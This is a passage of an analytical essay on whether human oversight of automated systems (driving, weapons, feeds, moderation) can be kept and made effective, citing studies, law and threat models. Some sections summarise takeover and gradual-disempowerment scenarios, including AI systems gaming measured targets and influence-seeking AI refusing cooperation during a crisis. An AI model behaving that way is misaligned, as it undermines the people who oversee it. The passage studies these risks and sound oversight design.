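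Pilots have used automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls fairly well even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

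If the same pattern holds elsewhere, the skills that fade first are the ones a supervisor needs most. An officer who approves targets, or a moderator who checks a classifier's decisions, does little manual work. Their job is to notice when something is wrong and work out what to do about it. Drivers of Level 2 cars probably lose less skill, because most learned to drive without the system and still steer through car parks and side streets. But as Bainbridge pointed out, they have to take over in the hardest conditions, which they may practise least.

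Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice sessions than students without one, but 17 percent lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The experiment lasted only a few sessions, so it is limited evidence about whole careers. But it suggests that a trainee who starts by approving a machine's answers may seem competent until the machine is unavailable.

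### Lost staff and new dependants

An organisation that dismisses employees can lose their skills much faster than the employees themselves would. The US Army corps that ran a targeting cell with 20 people instead of 2,000 could not return to the old method just by ordering it, and neither could a social media company that has dismissed most of its moderators.

Rebuilding a human workforce takes longer when fewer experienced people remain to teach the rest. Suppose a company needs 1,000 reviewers and each experienced reviewer can train two newcomers every three months, so that the workforce triples each quarter. Starting from 100 reviewers, the company has 300 after three months, 900 after six and more than enough after nine. Starting from 10, it needs 15 months. With none left, it has to hire from a competitor or work out the training again from scratch. Dismissing the last 10 reviewers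 therefore saves very little money compared with dismissing the first 900, but it may do more damage to the company's ability to return to human review.

YouTube could return to human review much more easily in 2020 because most of its reviewers were only temporarily unavailable. A company with the same software and error rate that had closed its review offices during the pandemic would have had to spend far more to restore human review.

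Other organisations also adapt to an automated system once they can count on it. Satellite navigation is an example from outside AI. Ports and delivery firms once managed without it, but they now plan their work on the assumption that the signal will be available. The consultancy London Economics estimated in 2017 that losing the signal for five days would cost Britain £5.2 billion.

Many shops, newspapers and political parties depend on recommendation feeds and have arranged much of what they publish around the way platforms rank posts. If a platform abandoned its ranking formula, some of them would lose most of their audience and would complain. Their complaints might be reasonable, but they would make it harder to withdraw a formula that is bad for readers.

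Robotaxi passengers still have alternatives. When California ordered Waymo's cars off its freeways, passengers could take a slower route or a different taxi. The same order would be much harder to give in a city that had closed its bus routes because robotaxis were cheaper. An air-defence crew already depends completely on automation for a few minutes at a time, because switching it off during a missile attack could kill them.

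### Competitors who do not wait

Someone able to take a decision back from software may still hesitate if doing so would help a rival. The table shows this choice for two armies, each of which can keep human approval for each attack or let software decide. Each cell lists the outcome's value to Army A first and to Army B second. The values are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
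|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping approval. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping approval. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

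Delegating is worth exactly one point more than holding back in either column, so a reliable penalty of more than one point for delegating would make holding back the better choice. The penalty could be a fine, a lost export market or a court-martial, as long as both sides expect it.

The armies could also hold back without a penalty if they meet repeatedly and can see what the other is doing. Suppose each keeps approval until it catches the other delegating, and delegates for ever afterwards. A cheat gets 4 a year until the rival notices and 2 a year from then on, compared with a steady 3 for keeping the agreement. If it takes k years to notice, and each army values next year's result at a fraction δ of this year's, the agreement holds when

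δ^k ≥ 1/2.

For the agreement to hold, the armies need to value next year at least half as much as this year if cheating comes to light after one year, and about 87% as much if it takes five. Slow detection can therefore destroy an agreement that both sides sincerely want. This is a serious problem for autonomous weapons, because satellites cannot show whether a rival has switched its drones from human approval to autonomous attack.

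In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use similar reasoning to reject a voluntary halt to advanced AI. They argue that militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and that without verification each side would continue for fear that the other was working in secret. They propose deterrence instead, with states threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. This threat is poorly suited to ordinary automation, because a government is unlikely to attack a data centre just because a rival's targeting staff has become faster.

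Competition can also make people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. They compare this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

The payoffs in the table hold only if delegating gives an army an advantage. If the software is so unreliable that an army that delegates alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back. Each army then needs only to be confident that the other will hold back, and that confidence is easier to provide than a penalty. If Amodei was right that current models are unreliable, armies that rush to put them in fully autonomous weapons have misjudged their own interests.

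The four systems provide some evidence of competitive pressure. Jamming in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards drones that can finish an attack without an operator. The students faced a similar pressure, since they would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok but wanted to be paid to leave on their own. But competition does not explain every decision to remove a person. Uber, for example, took the second operator out of its test cars while its competitor Cruise kept two.

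### How small steps could lead to catastrophe

Losing control of one vehicle fleet or one recommendation feed is a local problem if people elsewhere can step in. But several writers have argued that such losses could add up to a catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses control of its institutions.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of part of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He observed that even when people are free to criticise a machine, their criticism may come too late because they think much more slowly than it acts. If they can't interfere in time, they need to be sure that they gave the machine the purpose they really want. The crew of a Patriot battery in automatic mode could be in this position. However, Wiener was mainly concerned with individual machines, and a battery that fires too soon does not draw in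 the rest of the army.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how a whole society might slowly get into the same position. Machine learning makes people better at pursuing whatever they can measure, and it is easier to measure reported crime than safety, or a company's profit than whether its customers are better off. At first, the measures work well enough, and people correct the obvious failures. As the systems improve, they find more ways to raise the numbers without serving the purpose, such as discouraging victims from reporting crimes. Institutions still look successful by their own figures, while the people in them gradually lose the ability to see what is going wrong. Christiano also described a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that have learned to seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis. That would be active loss of control,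 which depends on further assumptions about the goals AI systems learn.

Elections, strikes and boycotts are supposed to correct institutions that stop serving people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these work partly because institutions need people. An employer listens to strikers because it cannot run the factory without them. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens employed and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, people could lose this influence without any AI system resisting them. A strike would cost the employer little, and the government could live on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues think that losing influence in one area would also weaken it in others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that made workers even less necessary.

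Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar process, which they call "erosion of control". In their scenario, AI first writes emails, then manages projects, and eventually runs supply chains too large for any person to follow. Because AI sets the pace, companies need more of it to keep up. By then people have lost the skills to take over, and switching the AI off would be like shutting down the power grid. Armed forces could not give it up without being outmatched. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

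Elsewhere in the same paper, they also recommend some of those decisions, calling AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command "increasingly essential" for a strong state. The two positions are compatible, since someone can expect competition to erode human control and still see no safe way to stay out of it. But by making such recommendations, people who expect this erosion may add to the competitive pressure themselves.

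### Which premises have evidence

The table lists the premises of the combined argument and compares them with the evidence from driving, weapons, feeds, moderation and the studies of skill.

| Premise | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People lose skills they stop using | Studies of pilots and, less clearly, doctors | Partly supported, but not measured over years in the four systems |
| Organisations give up the staff they would need to go back | Targeting cells and moderation teams | Supported |
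| Measures drift away from their purpose | Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" | Supported, though Facebook could still correct it |
| Rivals push one another to delegate | Jamming in Ukraine | Supported in war, mixed elsewhere |
| Withdrawal becomes too costly to use | Only brief cases, such as a missile attack | Mostly extrapolation |
| Losses in different sectors reinforce one another | None from the four systems | Extrapolation |
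| People cannot recover afterwards | None | Extrapolation |

The evidence is strongest for the early steps, and there is none for the last one, the catastrophe. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody could study it after it happened. Still, a long list of local failures cannot by itself show that the catastrophe is likely. A thousand badly moderated posts, for example, are good evidence about moderation but almost no evidence about whether governments will stop needing taxpayers.

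If each of the last three premises had an even chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be 12.5 percent. They are probably not independent. If withdrawal became impractical in banking, energy and defence at the same time, losses in one could spread much more easily to the others, and recovery would be harder. The argument therefore depends most on whether withdrawal does become impractical, which is also the premise people can most easily check as automation spreads.

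### Permission that institutions have withdrawn

Governments have repeatedly taken decisions back from machines. Before its November 2026 order against driverless cars, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades. The algorithm lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it after four days of protest.

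These cases suggest that delegation can be reversed, but they are limited evidence because each had a replacement ready. San Francisco still had taxi drivers, and the teachers had already submitted their grades. If the schools had stopped asking teachers for grades ten years earlier, the government would have had nothing to replace the algorithm with.

If the theory of gradual disempowerment is right, withdrawals should become slower, rarer or more partial as a technology spreads, even when its faults are equally serious. Testing this prediction is better than replying that every successful withdrawal so far happened early, when it was easy. That reply is fair, but it could be used to dismiss any evidence against the theory. If California could remove robotaxis from its freeways as quickly in 2036 as it did in 2026, despite having far more of them and far fewer human drivers, that would be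 good evidence against the theory.

Markets also correct some mistakes. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Customers had noticed the worse service, and the company wanted to keep them. This correction works less well when the people harmed are not the paying customers, as when someone else's car hits a pedestrian.

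Courts and voters can help such people, but often slowly. From 2016, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year. Many of the debts did not exist. After a court challenge, the government agreed in 2020 to refund A$721 million, and a new government set up a public inquiry after the 2022 election. The scheme ended, which supports the optimists, but it ran for more than three years with an error that a careful clerk could have spotted quickly. Kulveit and colleagues would add that voters had this influence because the government still needed them.

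A different objection is that people often lose nothing important when they give up a task. Lifts once had operators, and few passengers want them back or regret being unable to operate a lift by hand. A doctor who spends less time searching for growths may have more time to decide which patients need treatment. Di Nucci's control paradox describes this kind of gain.

This objection is right about most tasks, but it assumes that people can still tell whether the delegated work serves the larger goal. A lift passenger can tell by whether the doors open on the right floor. A commander who has delegated the choice of targets cannot tell as easily whether the attacks are helping to win the war, because the number of targets destroyed may rise even if they are not. Letting a skill disappear is therefore safer when people can check the result without it. Such checks are much harder for proofreading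 and medical diagnosis than for operating a lift.

### How experts rated the loss of human agency

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to assess 24 risks from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

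One of the risks that experts rated was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their own lives or become mentally weaker. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

Loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The experts' average estimate of the chance that loss of agency would have catastrophic results by 2030 was between 5 and 10 percent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic results meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse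 of democracy worldwide.

The experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, so the alarmingly high five-year figure for loss of agency may reflect the panel and the scale more than the risk itself. Some members had volunteered for the study, and people who work on AI risk are probably more worried about it than others. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do.

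Other features of the study could have made the rating too low. A process that takes decades would do little of its damage by 2030. The experts also judged severity by ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms, none of which directly measured whether people could still take back delegated decisions. Saeri and colleagues accept that their scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change.

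In their written comments, experts interpreted the category very differently. One feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off", and thought the next five years might be the only real chance to prevent this. Another described people who rely on chatbots for emotional support, and cited links to suicide. Both concerns are serious, but averaging the two experts' answers gives a poor estimate of how likely institutions are to lose control.

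Experts gave competition between AI developers or states a 17 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, but only 7 percent with practical precautions. This was one of the largest falls in the study, although Saeri and colleagues point out that higher initial risks have more room to fall. The drop suggests that many of the experts do not think this competition is inevitable.

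They were less hopeful about leaving it to the companies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, explains that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Rules that applied to all developers would reduce that disadvantage, just as a penalty of more than one point would let both armies keep human approval.

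## What makes human oversight effective

Rules that bind every competitor can let each one keep a person in charge of a decision without falling behind, but oversight is effective only if that person improves the decision. Several laws now require human oversight, and researchers have tested how much it improves decisions and which working arrangements help.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. Even after consenting, the person affected can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

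According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, lawyers had long worried that the word "solely" might exempt the rubber-stamping that Wagner calls quasi-automation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. It could argue that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

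The ruling is based on who has real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, rather than who signs the letter. But it doesn't specify how often a bank must depart from the score before the score stops being decisive. A bank whose staff lend to one in ten low-scoring applicants might reasonably claim that people make its decisions.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise among member states seemed to drop this change. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider reform in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force.

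Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

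These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as policing, border control, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

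Article 14 will also have little direct effect on driving, weapons, recommendation or moderation. The Act exempts military systems, leaves cars to separate vehicle rules, and does not list recommendation systems or moderation software as high-risk. Article 14 is much more likely to cover the border searches that Wagner described.

### Can a legal duty make things worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they mostly restrict fully automated decisions, require officials to keep their discretion, or require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rely on people to spot and correct faulty recommendations, but experiments suggest that people often can't.

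Green then argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none. Suppose a city wants to use software that predicts which parents will neglect their children, and critics say the predictions are unreliable. If the city promises that a social worker will review every case, the critics lose their best argument, and the city buys software it might otherwise have rejected. When the software makes a mistake, the city can blame the social worker.

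Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, criticized EU policy documents for recommending human oversight without taking account of decades of research on its shortcomings. Koulu also warned that once oversight becomes a legal procedure, it is harder to question whether it works at all.

Catching errors is only one reason to have people oversee machines. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) list others, including explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, and slowing a process down. A judge who rarely improves on a sentencing program's recommendations may still give a defendant someone to address. This is a good reason to keep the judge, but it doesn't make the program's mistakes less likely. A law that requires human oversight should therefore specify which of these jobs the person is meant to do.

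Another reply is that abolishing the duty might leave the faulty software running with nobody watching. SCHUFA's opponents also needed Article 22 to bring their case. Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review both. This answers the objection better than dropping the duty would, but an agency can produce favourable evidence from a short trial with attentive staff, who may behave differently two years later.

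### Does adding a person improve decisions?

The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), who combined the results of 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

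"When combinations of humans and AI are useful", a meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved on the people's own results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54.

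In one of the experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they were correct only 69 percent of the time. In another, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. A likely explanation is that people who were good at recognising birds could also tell when the AI was wrong, while people judging hotel reviews overruled it almost at random.

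Laws that add a person to a machine should be judged against the machine alone. The meta-analysis suggests that giving a person the final decision on a task the machine does better will usually make the average decision worse. That is a serious problem for oversight, but an average counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects ten loans and prevents one fatal misdiagnosis would look like a failure. Most of the experiments were short, and all appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before the best current models.

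Three experiments from 2025 tested more directly whether people correct a machine's mistakes. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those who got sound advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since the advice was wrong on only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial was small, but its participants had the kind of training that the AI Act's supporters hope will help.

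Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. An employer could not have relied on these people to remove the software's bias. However, the participants had no personal stake in who was chosen, and a manager who has to work with the new employee might look more closely.

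In the third experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's labels on images. Some only had to mark wrong labels, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong labels, probably because rejecting a label took them much more work than approving it. Officers who approve targets may face the same imbalance.

### Protecting the reviewer's own judgement

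A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first tends to look for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before the answer appears. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make meals more nutritious with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

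Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The extra step didn't lengthen the task. Judging first is therefore most useful when the reviewer is good at the task and a third person settles disagreements.

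Deliberate friction, such as a delay or an extra question, is meant to stop people from approving by habit. Beck's results suggest that approving should involve at least as much friction as rejecting. Friction also loses its effect if it appears every time, because people learn to click through it. Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction" for AI agents, which would interrupt only when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough in context to need a human check. This would reserve the reviewer's attention for doubtful cases, but, like remote assistance for driverless cars, it depends on the software detecting when it is uncertain.

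### Fewer cases and safer mistakes

People who have to approve too much get tired and stop reading what they approve. Tomašev and colleagues relate this fatigue to "span of control", a management research term for the number of workers one manager can direct effectively. Someone who oversees AI agents has a similar limit, beyond which fatigue makes their error rate too high. Critical work needs more overseers than routine work, so overseeing it costs more.

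When the number of alerts isn't limited, people can get into the habit of dismissing them. Prescribing software, for example, warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of its safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often correct, but a doctor with this habit can easily dismiss the one that matters.

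A cap on cases per reviewer can reduce errors caused by overwork. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked American laboratory staff were missing cervical cancers, US rules limited each technician to 100 slides a day. In 2010, Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues tested technicians using an imaging system that did much of the searching by showing them the parts of each slide most likely to be abnormal. Their accuracy still fell significantly when they examined more than 100 slides a day. The study was small, and the right cap would be different for reviewing weapons targets or social media posts.

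A cap on a reviewer's caseload also needs a rule for cases above the limit. If those cases wait for review, the system slows down. If they go through unreviewed, as they would when the system acts unless a human vetoes it, the cap keeps the reviewer from being overloaded but does not protect the people affected by those decisions.

Limiting what a system may do reduces the need for review. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. It designed software that can accept a simple claim, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, but cannot decline one. Complicated or incomplete claims go to an employee. A mistake by the software may cost the scheme money or delay a claim, but it can't by itself deny an injured person cover. Limiting the system is probably the most dependable measure here, because it still works when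 the reviewer is tired. It suits decisions in which one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, so it is harder to apply to a car, where braking and failing to brake can both kill.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would set a system's authority according to risk. Software would decide low-risk matters alone, propose decisions under mandatory human supervision at medium risk, and only assist people at high risk. They put content moderation in the middle group, but at Facebook's volumes people could supervise only by checking samples, so the category sounds stricter than it could be in practice. Their other condition, that a person's override must actually take effect, is more useful. Remote assistance for automated cars fails this condition if the car can reject the assistant's answers.

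### Finding out whether the review works

Planting known errors among real cases keeps reviewers alert and measures how many errors they catch. Airports have done this for decades, using software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test.

Planting errors in the material under review can help even a conscientious reviewer, because people miss things they rarely see and planting makes errors more common. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered, luggage-like images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the misses.

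Planting a hundred errors would measure the share of errors a reviewer catches to within about 10 percentage points. The measured share will be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. The organisation must also remove every planted case before anybody acts on it, which is easy for a deleted post but dangerous to get wrong for a false target. Planting errors in a car on a public road would be unsafe, so carmakers rely on cameras that watch the driver instead.

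Blind review of random samples finds kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant as test cases. A second person judges some cases from the original evidence, without seeing what the software or the first reviewer decided. The sample has to include cases the software did not flag, or reviewers can't find what it missed.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that independent checks can also change how reviewers behave. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had their measurements repeated at randomly chosen factories. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the repeat measurements may explain only part of the effect.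 Auditors under the usual system also had a financial reason to approve factories, which a bored content moderator does not have.

Adding a second reviewer to every case is less reliable, because two people who share a task often each do less, an effect psychologists call social loafing. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, which is better than a joint check, but each may still assume the other will look carefully.

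Publishing override rates lets outsiders see how often people overrule an automated system. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a domestic abuser will attack again, and auditors reported in 2022 that officers kept its rating in about 95 percent of cases. Outsiders cannot tell from the override rate alone whether officers are checking the ratings properly.

Combining the override rate with a blind sample of decisions and a test using planted errors can show whether reviewers are correcting the software's mistakes. Suppose software decides 100,000 cases, and a blind sample suggests that 2 percent, or 2,000, are wrong. Reviewers override 3,000 decisions, which looks diligent. But if they catch only 60 percent of planted errors, they have probably corrected about 1,200 real ones and missed 800. The other 1,800 overrides would then have replaced sound decisions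 with wrong ones. Publishing the override rate alone also makes it a proxy objective, because a manager can raise it by telling staff to reject more cases at random.

### Rehearsing shutdown

The authority to switch a system off is of little use if nobody has practised doing so. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital had installed new software on only seven of eight servers when an old program on the eighth began sending millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Staff could see that something was wrong but had no adequate procedure for responding. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

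A rehearsal would have shown Knight that its staff did not know how to stop the system. Rehearsals also keep manual skills from fading if they happen often enough. In a 2019 trial, Robert Anderson and colleagues assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation at different intervals. After a year, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months, 21 percent of those who practised every six months and 15 percent of those who practised once a year. An annual exercise may therefore satisfy an inspector but leave few people able to do the job.

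The rehearsal should also cover what happens after the switch, such as clearing stalled robotaxis from the streets. A platform could test its readiness by turning off automatic removals for one category of posts for a day and measuring how fast the review queue grew. This would let some harmful posts through, so spam would be a better choice than terrorism.

### Should the machine have to be better than people?

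John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that no measure can fully cure complacency. In high-stakes work, they would therefore generally let a decision tool replace a person only if it is significantly better than people at that task. Where a whole task is too hard for software, they would have designers automate only the parts that software does extremely well and give people the rest, so that people do active work instead of just monitoring a screen.

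The proposal has to work even though people check better tools less carefully. The table uses invented figures for a task that an unaided person gets wrong 8 percent of the time. It assumes that the reviewer never overturns a correct answer.

| Tool's error rate | Share of its errors the reviewer misses | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 10% | 70% | 7% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
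| 1% | 99% | 1% |

Cutting the tool's error rate from 20 percent to 10 percent makes the final decisions worse, because the reviewer checks less carefully and misses a larger share of the remaining errors. In general, halving a tool's errors makes decisions worse if the share of errors that reviewers miss more than doubles. If the tool improves further, the reviewer makes almost no difference to the final decisions.

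Zerilli and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the reviewer. It would allow the tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time, which beats an unaided person even if nobody checks it, but exclude the tool that is wrong 10 percent of the time, which beats a person only while somebody keeps checking. They make a cautious exception for tools so plainly unreliable that nobody trusts them blindly, like the first one in the table. They also warn that such a tool may improve until people start to trust it, without anyone noticing that over-trust has become a danger again.

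The rule gives sensible results for several systems discussed here. It would permit ordinary cruise control but not a car that steers itself well enough that the driver gets bored but still needs the driver's attention. It would also have kept analysts from deferring to Maven on identifying objects, which the analysts did more accurately.

A rule that depends on whether a tool is better than people is harder to apply when the tool is better on average but worse in particular situations, as Waymo's cars may be around school buses. The rule therefore has to apply to each kind of situation separately, and regulators may not discover which situations matter until something goes wrong. People also disagree about the right answer to some decisions, such as whether a joke is hateful, so "better than people" has no agreed meaning for those decisions.

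A tool can also stop being better than people when conditions change, as they did for Patriot in Iraq. To notice this, an organisation has to keep comparing the tool with staff who do the task without it, on a random share of cases, for as long as the tool is in use. Those cases will often get a worse decision than the tool would have made, which is hard to justify to a patient. Where the stakes are that high, staff can judge the same cases without seeing the tool's answer while the patient gets that answer, but the organisation then pays for the work twice.
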